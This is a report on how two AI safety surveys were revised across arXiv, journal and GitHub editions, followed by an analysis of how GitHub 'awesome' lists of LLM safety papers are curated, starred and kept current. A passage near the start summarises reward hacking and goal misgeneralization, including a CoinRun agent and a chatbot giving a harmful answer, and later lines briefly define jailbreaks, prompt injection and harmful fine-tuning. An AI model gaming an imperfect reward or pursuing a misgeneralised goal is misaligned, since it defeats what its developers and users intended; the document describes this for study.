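| Version | *AI Alignment* | Days since v1 | *Safety at Scale* | Days since v1 |
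|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 30 October 2023 | 0 | 2 February 2025 | 0 |
| v2 | 1 November 2023 | 2 | 12 February 2025 | 10 |
| v3 | 2 January 2024 | 64 | 19 March 2025 | 45 |
| v4 | 26 February 2024 | 119 | 2 June 2025 | 120 |
| v5 | 1 May 2024 | 184 | 2 August 2025 | 181 |
| v6 | 4 April 2025 | 522 | 14 April 2026 | 436 |

The fourth and fifth versions of the two surveys line up within a few days, surely by chance, since the lead authors work at different universities, Peking and Fudan. But both teams revised often for six months and then paused, 338 days in one case and 255 in the other. Their revisions had little else in common. Ji's team kept adjusting a text whose reference list stayed at about 800 entries, while Ma's team added hundreds of papers to a survey whose abstract barely changed.

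### *AI Alignment*: steady size, shifting text

The first revision took two days. In the v1 abstract, the authors used older names for the two halves of forward alignment, the training side of their scheme. They called learning from feedback "outer alignment" and used "inner alignment" for learning under distribution shift, when a system meets situations unlike its training. Outer alignment usually means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure the system learns it. In v2 the authors dropped these names but kept the categories.

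A likely reason appears in v4, from February 2024, where Ji and colleagues describe two ways training can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system scores well on an imperfect measure of what people want without doing what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the system keeps its skills but pursues a different goal in new conditions. Their example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that heads for the end of the level and ignores a coin the testers have moved. Reward hacking is roughly a failure of outer alignment, and goal misgeneralization a failure of inner alignment.

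The same behaviour can fit both descriptions, which can make the two failures hard to tell apart. Ji and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that gives a detailed, harmful answer. If the people who rated its answers in training would have marked this one down, the chatbot has misgeneralised. If they valued helpfulness so much that they would have marked it up, the chatbot has learned what they rewarded. Matching the chapters neatly to kinds of alignment would have hidden this difficulty, although Ji and colleagues may just have wanted to spare beginners two more terms.

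The 1 November 2023 edit counts as a content update because it changed a claim about how parts of the subject relate, even though the field cannot have changed much since 30 October. Anyone who downloaded the survey on its first day has a copy containing a claim that the authors withdrew two days later.

In a forum post announcing the survey, Ji and colleagues asked readers to point out missing references and anything unclear or misstated. The only substantive comment praised the explanations of scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check) and didn't mention any errors. Whatever prompted the later revisions probably reached the team some other way.

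By v4 the survey covered events and research that came after v1. The v4 introduction describes the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held on 1 and 2 November 2023. The authors write that the UK "have hosted" the summit, then give its objectives in the present tense, as though it were still to come, and finally report the outcome. They seem to have updated an older paragraph by changing one verb and adding an ending.

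A larger addition covers weak-to-strong generalization, the question of whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. OpenAI introduced the idea under that name in December 2023, and within about ten weeks the survey had a section on it. The section comes after scalable oversight in the chapter on learning from feedback. It begins on page 31 and the next chapter on page 32, so it can't be much longer than a page in a main text of about 60. Still, this is the kind of update people hope for when authors promise them, because somebody read the new work and decided where it belonged in the survey.

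New dates in the citations are weaker evidence. The February text dates Ngo and colleagues' paper on the alignment problem to 2024, the year of its conference edition, though it first appeared on arXiv in 2022. A recent year in a reference list may therefore mean only that someone filled in an older paper's publication details.

A survey can also need corrections unrelated to new papers. In v4, Ji and colleagues present Superalignment, an OpenAI project to build an automated alignment researcher, as "a potential solution" to the risks of misaligned systems. OpenAI disbanded the team behind it in May 2024, the month v5 appeared. If the passage stayed in v5, it was out of date within weeks and remained in the newest version for most of a year.

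Version 6 appeared in April 2025. The arXiv record describes the survey as "Continually updated", but the reference count was still close to 800, as it had been 17 months earlier. The authors may have replaced old references with new ones, but they are unlikely to have added many without also removing many. Keeping pace with the field over those 17 months would have required either considerable growth or a change in the criteria for inclusion. "Continually" is accurate for the first six months but overstates how much the survey was updated after that. Version 6 was still the latest recorded on 5 December 2026, when it was 610 days old.

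### Authors, addresses and editions

Even the list of authors differs between the paper and its arXiv record. The survey by Ji and colleagues began with 25 authors. The first page of v4 lists 24, without Yingshan Lei and in a slightly different order, but a library's copy of the arXiv record from May 2024 still lists all 25 in the old order. Authors type the names on an arXiv record into a form, separately from the file they upload, so it is easy to change one and forget the other.

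The abstracts also differ. The one in the v4 file has sentences on particular methods, including training from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately difficult inputs. The abstract on the May 2024 record lacks those sentences. Comparing records is therefore a poor substitute for comparing files, though it is much quicker.

Ji and colleagues created their GitHub repository on 1 November 2023, the date of v2. When an indexing site checked it in May 2025, the last recorded change was from 2 November 2023, about 37 hours after the repository was created. The README opens with a note that the repository is "not the main focus" and refers visitors to the website and the arXiv paper. The repository had still gathered 133 stars.

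In February 2026, PKU-Alignment's *AlignmentSurvey* repository on GitHub had 15 commits from two contributors. Its suggested citation still listed the 25 authors from 2023, including Lei. Researchers who copy that citation will list different authors from those on the first page of v4.

The README also tells readers how to report mistakes. They can open an issue or email one of six authors and copy the other five, so that the message doesn't get lost, and the team guarantees a "timely and thoughtful response". This arrangement is sensible for the weeks after a launch, but a reader who spots an error can't check whether somebody has already reported it by email or what the authors replied.

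The team promised to update the website continually. The promise appears in the February 2024 text, on the May 2024 record and in a Chinese edition from July 2024, but none of them gives a date for the site's last update, so readers can't tell from them whether the team has kept it. The date of the last addition to the site, printed on the survey's first page, would have been more useful than the word "continually".

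The Chinese edition, *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), condensed the subject into 21 pages for a conference on computational linguistics. Only four of the survey's authors are named on it. Its abstract keeps the four aims and the division into forward and backward alignment. It also includes a sentence about the hundreds of experts and public figures who have voiced concern about AI risk, which the English abstract of v4 doesn't have. The four authors may have worked from an earlier English draft.

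The Chinese abstract links to the survey's base identifier for a fuller discussion. That link opened v5 in July 2024 and has opened v6 since April 2025, so the long text changes while the short edition stays the same.

*ACM Computing Surveys* printed its edition of *AI Alignment* in April 2026. Crossref, a registry where many publishers record their articles, lists 225 references for it. At least 575 of the roughly 800 references in the arXiv version (more than 70%) are missing from that list.

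Dropping one chapter probably wouldn't explain so large a loss. The longest chapter in v4, on learning from feedback, takes up 16 of about 57 pages, and governance takes up about five. Unless the references were bunched very unevenly, cutting any one chapter would have removed fewer than a third of them. The authors either thinned the references throughout or cut several chapters heavily, unless some references are in an online appendix that Crossref doesn't count.

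The difference matters to readers who prefer the journal edition because experts have reviewed it. That edition has 225 references and the arXiv version has 800, so the journal's peer review didn't cover everything in the arXiv version. A student looking for papers is better off with the arXiv version, while a policymaker who wants a shorter, peer-reviewed account may be better off with the journal edition. A passage in one may not appear in the other.

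### *Safety at Scale*: more papers in the same frame

The way Ma's team set up their survey made it easier to enlarge. Their method and promises appear on the companion list, *Awesome-Large-Model-Safety*, by xingjunm. The team searched by keyword for papers on particular kinds of model and threat, then removed by hand those that weren't about safety or weren't technical. They sorted the rest by model, by attack or defence, and by technique. The categories include six kinds of model, from image systems to agents (systems that use a large model to act by themselves), and ten types of attack.

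The survey briefly describes each paper's main ideas and approach, without technical details or an analysis of its experiments. To add a paper, the authors need to find its place in the scheme and write a few sentences. The short entries make the survey a good index but a weaker guide to which results to believe, because they don't cover how well each method worked.

The survey grew from 390 papers at the start to 706 in v6, an increase of 81%. The March 2025 version had 47 pages and 11 tables, and v6 has 60 pages and 14 tables, an increase of only 28% in length. If the March version still covered the original 390 papers, as seems likely, the average space per paper fell by almost a third. A change of layout could account for part of that drop.

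Some of the 316 extra papers may be older work that the first search missed, and the team invited authors to send in their papers, so the increase doesn't show how much new research appeared between versions. Counting the papers in each version by year of publication would separate new research from older papers added late.

The abstract of the journal edition, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2025, doesn't show that the survey had nearly doubled its coverage. It is almost word for word the abstract on the March arXiv record. "Each type of attacks" has become "each type of attack", agents are "large-model-powered" instead of "large-model-based", and the abstract now ends with a link to the companion list. The descriptions of the taxonomy and the open challenges are the same.

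The title changed from *A Comprehensive Survey of Large Model Safety* to *A Comprehensive Survey of Large Model and Agent Safety*, but the survey gained no new chapter. The March abstract already listed agents among the six kinds of system and mentioned threats specific to them. Agents were a more prominent topic by the autumn, and the new title makes the survey easier to find for people who search for them.

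The last arXiv revision of Ma and colleagues' survey, v6, is the hardest to interpret. It appeared eight months after v5, but the two files are the same size, which suggests that v6 added little or nothing. Versions 2 and 3 also match in size.

The team may have submitted v6 only to correct the comments field after publication, which on arXiv requires a new version. That would explain the match. If so, v6 has the same text as the August 2025 version, and its April 2026 date makes the survey look eight months more current than it is. A reader would have to download and compare both files to check.

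### The journal edition and the list

The publisher's edition came out in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security* on 15 September 2025, 44 days after v5. It takes up 216 pages of the volume (254–469), compared with 60 for v6 on arXiv. The page layouts differ, so the published text isn't necessarily more than three times as long. The publisher charges $320 for the e-book, so most readers will presumably use the free arXiv version.

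The journal edition has 48 authors, one more than the March arXiv record, with the addition of Yutao Wu of Deakin University. The tenth author is Yunhan Zhao on arXiv but Yunhao Zhao on the publisher's page, a trivial slip that can split an author's publications between two names in a database.

Both the arXiv record and the publisher's page direct readers to the companion list. Under its heading "Missing Papers", xingjunm writes that the team will "keep updating this survey". A note a few lines below describes the August 2025 revision as "our final planned update" and adds that further substantial revisions "may not be possible".

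The two statements could both be true if "updating" means adding links to the list and "final" refers to the paper, but the first sentence is also about the survey. More likely, someone wrote the promise at launch, then added the note after the August revision without deleting the earlier text. The newer statement is more credible.

A form between them lets researchers submit their own papers "for citation". This is efficient for a team of this size, because the people most likely to notice that a paper is missing are those who wrote it. The submissions will be biased toward researchers who want citations and know about the form, though the team's keyword search should limit the harm. A form also leaves less of a public record than a GitHub issue, so outsiders can't easily tell how many papers came in this way or how many the team refused.

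The purpose of the submission form has become unclear. Before August 2025, an author who filled it in could hope to be cited in the next version of the survey. Someone who fills it in now might get a link on the list, but the team has given no reason to expect another version. The button is still labeled "Submit Your Paper", and an author could easily miss the note underneath.

The list's introduction is also out of date. It still gives a total of 390 papers and statistics based on them, such as that language models and image generators account for over 60% of the research. But the list now includes papers from conferences held in the summer of 2025, months after v1. Whoever added them didn't recount the total or redo the charts, which would have been much more work than adding a link.

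Old figures then spread to places that the team doesn't control. SourcePulse, a site that summarises GitHub projects, repeats the figure of 390 and the 60% share on its page for *Awesome-Large-Model-Safety*. In April 2026 the page also showed that someone had changed the repository three weeks earlier and that the list had 256 stars. Of these, 27, or more than a tenth, came from the previous 30 days, long after the final planned update. The people who added them found a maintained list whose introduction still described the survey of early 2025.

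| Document | Title refers to | Authors | Papers covered | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv v3, March 2025 | Large model safety | 47 | Probably 390 | 47 |
| Journal edition, September 2025 | Large model and agent safety | 48 | Not in the abstract | 216 |
| arXiv v6, April 2026 | Large model and agent safety | 48 | 706 | 60 |
| Companion list, April 2026 | Large model safety | None named in the introduction | 390, by its own count | Web page |

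### Why the editions drift apart

Surveys may stop changing once a journal publishes them. *Safety at Scale* is consistent with this, since its team made the last major revision six weeks before publication and called it final. Publication gives authors a reason to stop, because any later change would make the arXiv text differ from the version the journal approved.

*AI Alignment* fits less well. Its burst of revisions ended in May 2024, almost two years before the printed journal edition, so publication can't have ended it. The sixth version may have been related to peer review, since it came a year before the print date and journals often take about that long, but it could equally have been another irregular update. The two surveys show only that frequent revisions stopped after six months in both cases and that a journal edition didn't restart them.

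arXiv's daily emails don't announce revisions after version 5, so subscribers could have learned of every version from each survey's first six months, but not of either survey's v6. This probably did little harm for *Safety at Scale*, but the first revision of *AI Alignment* in almost a year went out without an email. If Ji's team had waited two days to post v1 and removed the outer and inner labels first, the April 2025 text would have been version 5, and arXiv would have announced it.

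The documents drift apart because nothing connects them. Uploading a new file to arXiv doesn't change the paper count on GitHub, and dropping an author from a first page doesn't alter the suggested citation in a README. Someone has to remember each place and edit it by hand. By the summer of 2024, Ji's team had at least four places to keep consistent: the arXiv file, the arXiv record, the repository and the website. A short checklist for each new version would have caught most of the discrepancies here and taken far less time than reading new papers.

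Even the details of a journal edition vary from one reference list to another. The publisher's suggested citation for *Safety at Scale* gives the year as 2025 and the pages as 254 to 469, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) follows it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) cites the same volume and issue but gives the year as 2026 and the pages as 1 to 240. Readers can find the survey from either reference, but to find a particular page they need to know which numbering is being used, because page 240 would be near the end of the survey in one and before its beginning in the other.

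## Who keeps the GitHub lists and how papers get onto them

Anyone with a GitHub account can start a paper list and decide what goes on it. Nobody has to approve the list first, whereas arXiv's moderators check every survey before it appears. Many safety lists still look alike because their maintainers copied a format that the programmer Sindre Sorhus made popular.

### The awesome convention

Sorhus created a repository called "awesome" on 11 July 2014. It is a list of lists, and each entry links to a collection of resources on one subject. The subjects range from command-line programs to fantasy books, according to *Awesome Lists* on Ecosyste.ms, a site that compiles public data about software projects. Other people began starting the names of their own lists with the word. Wu et al. interviewed 16 people who kept lists on GitHub, and 11 had used the word. Ten said that Sorhus's list had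 inspired them, and four hoped he would add theirs to it.

Sorhus wanted lists to be selective. *The awesome manifesto* (2015), in the sindresorhus/awesome repository, describes an awesome list as "a curation, not a collection". It says maintainers should include only things that they or another contributor can personally recommend, and should leave things out rather than include too much.

By January 2026 Sorhus had a long checklist for anyone who wanted a list added to his. *Add LLM Papers* (puneet-chandna, 2026), a pull request submitting a list of influential papers on language models, includes a copy of the checklist. A list must be at least 30 days old, have a Creative Commons licence, and include instructions for contributors, and it can't be generated by a script. Applicants must post a comment containing only the word "unicorn" to show that they have read everything. They must also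 review at least two other applications and point out actual mistakes, since "looks good" doesn't count as a review.

puneet-chandna posted the unicorn. Two outsiders approved of the list, although one admitted to not having run the program that checks the formatting. The application was still open 20 days later. Outsiders can comment, but only someone with control of the repository can accept an application, and in practice that is mostly one person. An automated analysis from May 2026, RepoPilot's *sindresorhus/awesome*, attributes 78% of the commits to a single contributor. At some point Sorhus stopped taking pull requests for a while to catch up with the backlog, as a notice in Ecosyste.ms' copy of *awesome* shows.

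AI has lengthened the queue of applications to Sorhus's project. According to ghtrends, an unsigned guide to GitHub projects, the project rejects AI-generated lists and now requires applicants to review four other applications. It also rejected an application from a curator who had used an AI agent only to get through the formatting check, and the curator asked for a clearer policy.

Safety researchers mostly took the name and the badge, a small image that anyone can paste into a README, without going through admission. *Awesome-LLM-Safety* has the badge, and Ecosyste.ms found six other lists that link to the project, but Sorhus's wasn't among them. *Awesome-LLM-Safety* would fail his 2026 checklist on details such as the capital letters in its name. *Awesome-LM-SSP*, a reading list on the safety, security and privacy of large models, also has capitals in its name, and it uses a type of software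 licence that he doesn't accept. These faults are trivial, but they show that the badge isn't evidence that anyone outside the project has looked at the list.

### From a new paper to an entry

CryptoAILab's *Awesome-LM-SSP* has an unusually clear procedure for adding papers. Someone suggesting a paper first looks it up in a shared spreadsheet that holds the details of every entry. If it's missing, they open an issue and fill in a table with seven columns: title, link, code, venue, classification, model type, and comment. The organisers then decide whether to add it. If the paper is already there but a conference has since accepted it, they leave a note in the relevant cell of the spreadsheet instead.

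The person who suggests a paper therefore also proposes its category. The scheme has 25 categories under three headings, and some of the choices are debatable. Side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a system takes to answer, have one category under security and another under privacy. Safety covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Other maintainers put jailbreaks on security lists, so a student looking for papers on them may have to search under both safety and security.

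ydyjya avoids some of these choices on *Awesome-LLM-Safety* by listing an item under every heading that fits. A test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, for example, appears under both misinformation and datasets. This helps readers who look at only one heading, though it makes the list seem longer than it is. Authors suggest single papers through issues, while anyone who has compiled the safety papers from a whole conference can send a pull request.

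Neither list gives criteria for rejecting an on-topic paper. ydyjya invites "insightful work", but most authors would describe their own work that way. A list can be good without a stated standard, but when a paper is missing, readers can't tell whether the maintainer rejected it or never saw it.

### Why people keep lists

The best evidence on why people keep curated lists comes from interviews with programmers. In December 2015 Wu et al. searched GitHub for the phrase "curated list", found 896 repositories, and emailed 172 of the owners. Sixteen agreed to an interview by text chat, 14 of them professional software engineers.

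Fifteen of the 16 maintainers kept a list partly because they needed it themselves. Several made one to avoid searching for the same resources repeatedly. Ten also wanted to help other people, and five wanted recognition from their peers. The maintainers chose GitHub mainly because they knew how it worked and the people who would use a list were already there.

They also had complaints. Seven disliked the format because a long README is tiring to read and hard to search. One said the length of some lists "defeats the purpose", and another was so put off by a popular list that he made a shorter one. Five found the upkeep too much work, and five had trouble getting people to notice their lists or contribute to them.

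One complaint is that readers of a list have no easy way to express doubts about an entry, and one participant wanted like and dislike buttons. This matters more for research than for software. A programmer who picks a bad tool from a list will probably find out when it doesn't work, but a student who picks a paper that later experiments have contradicted may never find out, because its line in the table looks like every other line.

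Wu et al. also noticed that none of the 16 specifically mentioned enjoyment, which earlier research had found to be the main reason people work on open-source software. That earlier research also suggested that a wish to help others doesn't keep volunteers going for long. If so, a list may depend on its maintainer's own need for it, and a researcher's need can end with a thesis or a change of subject. Wu et al.'s study can't confirm this for safety lists, because it is a decade old, fewer than one in ten of the people contacted took part, and all but one of the participants' lists were about software development.

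### Who maintains the safety lists

Popular lists have usually belonged to individuals. In *The Rise of Curation on GitHub* (2015), Wu and colleagues compared 49 popular lists with 1,384 popular software projects. Individuals owned 47 of the lists (96%) but only 62% of the software projects. Nearly 80% of the list owners had fewer than 100 GitHub followers when they began.

Zhenhong Zhou keeps *Awesome-LLM-Safety* under the GitHub username ydyjya. In late 2024, Zhou was a final-year master's student in Beijing and an intern at Tongyi, an AI group at the Chinese company Alibaba, and was looking for a PhD place. The list's front page credits two other GitHub users with collecting the safety papers from a 2024 conference, but gives only Zhou's contact address.

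*LLM Security & Privacy* is a collection of reading notes maintained by one researcher, the GitHub user chawins, who was reading and organising the papers anyway and decided to share the results. In the introduction, chawins writes that updates come "whenever my willpower reaches a certain threshold" and that the notes on another site, Notion, are more up to date than the GitHub copy. A star next to a paper means that chawins likes it and, according to the key, isn't a judgement of the paper's quality.

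CryptoAILab names five organisers of *Awesome-LM-SSP* and describes the papers as "manually collected". The repository used to be under the account ThuCCSLab, a name that suggests a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A laboratory can replace a student who leaves, so a list like this is more likely to continue after any one person loses interest.

Companies keep lists too. Corca-ai, apparently a company account, hosts *awesome llm security*. Most papers on the list get one line with a title, a month, and sometimes a conference and a one-word tag. The list also covers software tools, blogs and newsletters, which a practitioner may need more than papers. Contributions are welcome if they follow its guidelines.

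Lists on interpretability vary more in how much information they give. The companion list to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* gives paper titles by topic. *phil interp papers*, a list on the philosophy of interpretability, adds explanations to its links and marks the especially recommended ones. Its maintainers invite researchers to send pull requests with papers and explanations of their own.

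*An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, the most selective example, is a forum post rather than a GitHub list. In it, one researcher explains what is good about each paper and which parts to skim. It is a heavily rewritten version of a list from two years earlier. It comes closer to Sorhus's idea of personal recommendation than most of the lists with "awesome" in their names, and a newcomer would probably learn more from it in a weekend than from a table of two thousand titles.

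### How much one or two people do

GitHub's commit records show roughly how contributors divide the work. Ecosyste.ms counts 351 commits by eight authors for *Awesome-LM-SSP* and gives it a "development distribution score" of 0.593. The score is 1 minus the busiest author's share of the commits, so that author made about 41% of them, or 143. The other seven averaged about 30 each.

The score can make a project look less dependent on one person than it is, because someone who commits under two email addresses can be counted as two authors. On the Ecosyste.ms page for an unrelated project, *josprox/JosSecurity*, the busiest author made 70 of 71 commits, which gives a score of 0.014. The other commit came from an author with the same name and a different email address, almost certainly the same person, so the score should be zero. *Awesome-LM-SSP* may likewise have fewer than eight authors,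 and its busiest may have made more than 41% of the commits.

Still, the work is divided more evenly on this list than on Sorhus's own list or in the repository for *AI Alignment*, which had only two contributors. This is also the only one of these safety lists with a full commit count. A list with five organisers is likely to share the work better than one with a single maintainer.

Pull requests show how much of a list comes from outside contributors. Ecosyste.ms has pull request counts for *ydyjya / awesome-llm-safety*, *ThuCCSLab / Awesome-LM-SSP* and, for comparison, *Hannibal046 / Awesome-LLM*, a general list about language models.

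| List | Pull requests | People who sent them | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Awesome-LLM-Safety* | 14 | 11 | 4 (29%) |
| *Awesome-LM-SSP* | 11 | 8 | 2 (18%) |
| *Awesome-LLM* | 115 | 94 | 91 (79%) |

The pull request figures probably exaggerate how much stricter the safety lists' maintainers are. Both lists' maintainers ask people to suggest single papers through issues. If someone sends a pull request instead, a maintainer can add the paper by hand and close the request, which then counts as not accepted. The two lists had also received a total of 21 issues, some of which must have led to new entries.

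For the same reason, commit counts show who edited the file, not who found the papers. When an author suggests a paper through an issue, the maintainer makes the commit. But even if every issue and pull request on *Awesome-LM-SSP* had led to an entry, that would account for only 20 of the list's 2,352 papers, unless some contained many papers at once. The organisers must have found nearly all the rest or received them some other way.

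### Four ways of choosing papers

Maintainers can add papers from their own reading, from authors who nominate their work, or from a keyword search they filter by hand, or they can use a script that adds papers from arXiv automatically. Many combine their own reading with nominations.

| Method | What it tends to miss | Who filters the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's reading | Work outside the maintainer's own research | The maintainer, while reading |
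| Nominations | Papers whose authors don't know the list or don't like to promote themselves | The maintainer, if anyone |
| Keyword search and manual filtering | Papers that use different words | The maintainer, from a long list of results |
| Automatic arXiv feed | Papers that use different words or aren't on arXiv | The reader |

Reading each paper produces the best entries because the maintainer knows what is in it, but it's slow. Nominations are quick and take little effort, but authors are poor judges of their own papers, so a list that accepts every nomination will fill up with work by people who are good at publicity. For *Safety at Scale*, Ma's team combined nominations with a keyword search.

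A script can keep a list current by querying arXiv every day for terms such as "jailbreak" and copying the matches into a README. But it doesn't distinguish major results from minor ones, and Sorhus's rule against generated pages would keep the list out of his index. An automatic feed is the least useful kind of list to share, because readers who want one can set up their own search alert.

### SafetyPrompts.com, a list with a stated method

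Few maintainers explain how they found their entries. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) does so for SafetyPrompts.com, which lists open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. These datasets are usually collections of prompts, such as harmful requests that a model should refuse. Finding datasets is much the same problem as finding papers, although datasets are easier to count.

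In January 2024 the team put 44 datasets on the site, drawn from earlier work and their own knowledge of the field. Over the next few months they publicised it on Twitter and Reddit and asked for suggestions, which brought in 51 more. Then they did a snowball search, reading the papers behind those 95 datasets for references to others and doing the same with every new dataset they found. This added 49, for a total of 144. They included only datasets that were public before 17 December 2024.

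They also published their criteria. A dataset had to consist of text, be free to download from GitHub or Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), and deal explicitly with some aspect of safety. Two authors reviewed each candidate, and the project's repository lists the reason for every exclusion, so outsiders can check and dispute these decisions.

The figures give a rough estimate of how much experts miss when they work from memory. Of the 144 datasets, 85 came out before 2024. The first version of the site had 44, so it lacked at least 41 of those 85, or nearly half. A student working alone would probably miss more than these specialists, who set out to make a catalogue. These omissions are the best argument against relying on a maintainer's reading, though specialists presumably remember the more important datasets.

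Röttger and colleagues rejected keyword search as the main method because it returned too many irrelevant results and missed relevant papers. Searching Google Scholar for "language model", "safety" and "dataset" together gave thousands of results, but missed work that never uses the word "safety", such as tests for social bias or collections of toxic conversations. An automatic feed has the same problems, with nobody to remove the irrelevant results.

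Snowballing, or following papers' references, tends to miss the newest datasets because a paper can cite only work that already exists. Public suggestions help fill this gap, since people who have just released something are keen to mention it. The two methods complement each other, and a paper list could combine them in the same way.

Röttger and colleagues report that 113 of the 144 datasets are only in English, and describe this as a gap in the research. There probably is a gap, but where they looked may also have affected what they found. They asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, both of which China blocks, and a snowball search that starts from mostly English papers will lead mainly to more of them. Some datasets in other languages may therefore be missing from the list. The team accepts that it has probably overlooked some datasets and planned to add them to the site.

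### What maintainers and authors gain

Keeping a list brings no salary and little academic credit, but it can help a career. One maintainer told Wu et al. that her list had helped her get her job, and a company approached another interviewee about working together. When Zhou was applying for PhD places, *Awesome-LLM-Safety* was the first project on Zhou's public profile and by far the best known in AI safety, with 852 stars.

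Survey authors have a more direct reason to keep a list, because someone who finds it may go on to read the survey and cite it. A repository's one-line description on GitHub normally explains its subject. But on Context Awesome's page for *awesome-mllm-safety*, a companion list about models that handle images as well as text, the description is "Accepted by IJCAI-24 Survey Track", which refers to the survey's acceptance by a large AI conference rather than to the list's contents.

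A place on a popular list brings a new paper more readers. ydyjya also offers a promotional spot on the front page, for up to a month, to researchers who want more people to read their recent work. The offer is under the heading "Advertisement", with no stated price or standard that the paper has to meet. It may just be a favour to colleagues, and it's better to offer such spots openly than to arrange them privately. But on the same page ydyjya promises beginners a careful selection of classic and influential papers, and a beginner might not be able to tell a paper that the maintainer chose from one whose author asked for the space.

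### What stars measure

Some maintainers ask readers to star their repositories. The companion list for the survey on language abilities asks for a star from readers who benefit from the project, and the maintainers of *phil interp papers* suggest starring the repository as a way to follow new research. Stars can also be an entry requirement. The *Contribution Guidelines* for sindresorhus/awesome-nodejs, Sorhus's list of tools for the Node.js programming system, say a project must have at least 30 stars before anyone may submit it. When Sorhus updated those guidelines in 2020, he complained about having to review "throwaway projects" that he later had to remove.

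Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked GitHub users why they star repositories. For most of the 5,000 most-starred repositories, they emailed one person who had recently starred the project, and they received 791 replies. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason for the star | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Liked the project | 52.5% |
| Wanted to find it again | 51.1% |
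| Used it, then or earlier | 36.7% |
| Followed a recommendation | 4.6% |

Only about a third mentioned using the project. The repositories were mostly software, and the share might be even lower for paper lists, which are easy to save to read later. Many of the stars on a safety list could come from people who meant to return to it.

People treat a repository's star count as a recommendation. In Borges and Valente's survey, 73% of respondents said they consider stars before using or contributing to a project. Borges and Valente warn that choosing by stars favours projects with active marketing, and they found that repositories tend to gain stars fastest just after release. An early list that got attention on social media can therefore stay ahead of a better one that started later.

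Stars can also be bought from sellers who control many GitHub accounts, and the public count doesn't separate bought stars from the rest. The Linux Foundation warns on its LFX Insights site that star counts can be "susceptible to targeted promotion". There is no evidence that any of the safety lists described here bought stars, but 30 would be enough to meet the threshold for Sorhus's Node.js list, and a few hundred would give a new safety list as many as some established ones.

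## How often the lists are updated and how they fall behind

A list can keep gaining stars long after its maintainers stop working on it. Nobody changed Corca-ai's *awesome llm security* list between 20 August 2025 and 13 November 2026, but in the last four months of that period its stars rose from 1,599 to 1,721, about one a day. These figures come from a page on Enterprise DNA, a site that catalogues software projects, which also includes "Regularly updated with new papers and tools" among the list's strengths.

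### How to tell whether a list is alive

The date of the last content update is the most useful measure of how current a list is. A reader can find it in the commit history of the file that holds the papers, skipping commits that only fixed spelling or formatting. Index sites often give the date of the last commit of any kind, which is easier to find but less informative.

Readers can calculate how many papers are added to a list per month from its counts on two known dates, found in Git's history or in copies on other sites. A rate measured early usually overstates the later pace, because maintainers start with a backlog. CryptoAILab, for example, added 108 papers from a single conference eight days after releasing *Awesome-LM-SSP*.

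The quickest way to check whether a list is still updated is to look at the date of its newest paper. A recent date proves that somebody edited the list after that paper came out, but an old date is weaker evidence that updates have stopped, because the maintainer may keep new papers in another file.

Unanswered issues and pull requests show whether anyone is responding. On *awesome llm security*, the median wait for a first reply to an issue was 238 days, and 19 issues were open in November 2026. On *Awesome-LLM-Safety*, Ecosyste.ms recorded an average of four days to close an issue and seven to close a pull request. However, a quickly closed request can be one that was rejected, and a list can have no unanswered requests because nobody submits any.

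Some easily checked signs of recent updates describe the index site rather than the list. In June 2026, Context Awesome's page for *awesome llm security* showed "32 min ago" under "Last Refreshed", which was when Context Awesome had last updated its own page. The list's last commit was ten months earlier.

Enterprise DNA also gives each project a health score, and *awesome llm security* gets 19 out of 100. A low score is fair, but the list unfairly loses points for having no releases in 90 days. Releases are packaged editions of a program, which paper lists rarely have, so an active list would lose the same points.

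### Nine lists compared

Index sites are still useful for comparing lists, because many of them record the last commit and the number of stars. For interpretability, SourcePulse has records for *awesome-llm-interpretability*, *awesome-mechanistic-interpretability-lm-papers* and *awesome-llm-understanding-mechanism*, and Ecosyste.ms has an entry on its *mechanistic interpretability* topic page.

Two smaller safety lists each cover one kind of attack. Context Awesome's *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers* is about attacks that weaken a model's safeguards by training it further. SourcePulse's *Adversarial_Examples_Papers* is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model get them wrong.

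| List | Observed | Time since last known change | Stars | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Awesome-LM-SSP* | February 2026 | 2 days | 1,866 | SourcePulse |
| *Awesome-LLM-Safety* | About August 2025 | 4 days | 1,508 | SourcePulse |
| *awesome llm security* | 13 November 2026 | 15 months | 1,721 | Enterprise DNA |
| *awesome_llm-harmful-fine-tuning-papers* | June 2026 | 6 months at most | 245 | Context Awesome |
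| *Adversarial_Examples_Papers* | November 2025 or later | 1 day | 353 | SourcePulse |
| *awesome-llm-interpretability* | January 2026 | 6 months | 1,460 | SourcePulse |
| *awesome-llm-understanding-mechanism* | April 2026 | 7 months | 614 | SourcePulse |
| *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models* | July 2025 | 8 months | 343 | Ecosyste.ms |
| *awesome-mechanistic-interpretability-lm-papers* | October 2026 | At least a year | 272 | SourcePulse |

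The figure for the fine-tuning list comes from its newest known entry, a paper from December 2025. The other figures come from commit dates, and those commits may not have added papers.

Star counts don't show which lists are current. The fine-tuning list has about a seventh as many stars as *awesome llm security*, but it includes a paper that came out months after *awesome llm security* last changed.

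All four interpretability lists had gone at least six months without a change, while three of the five safety and security lists had changed within the previous week. With so few lists, this difference could be due to chance. The lists were also observed in different months, so one that was inactive in July 2025 may have been active again by December. Context Awesome's *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models* had 401 stars in June 2026, up from 343, but the increase doesn't show that anyone had resumed updating it.

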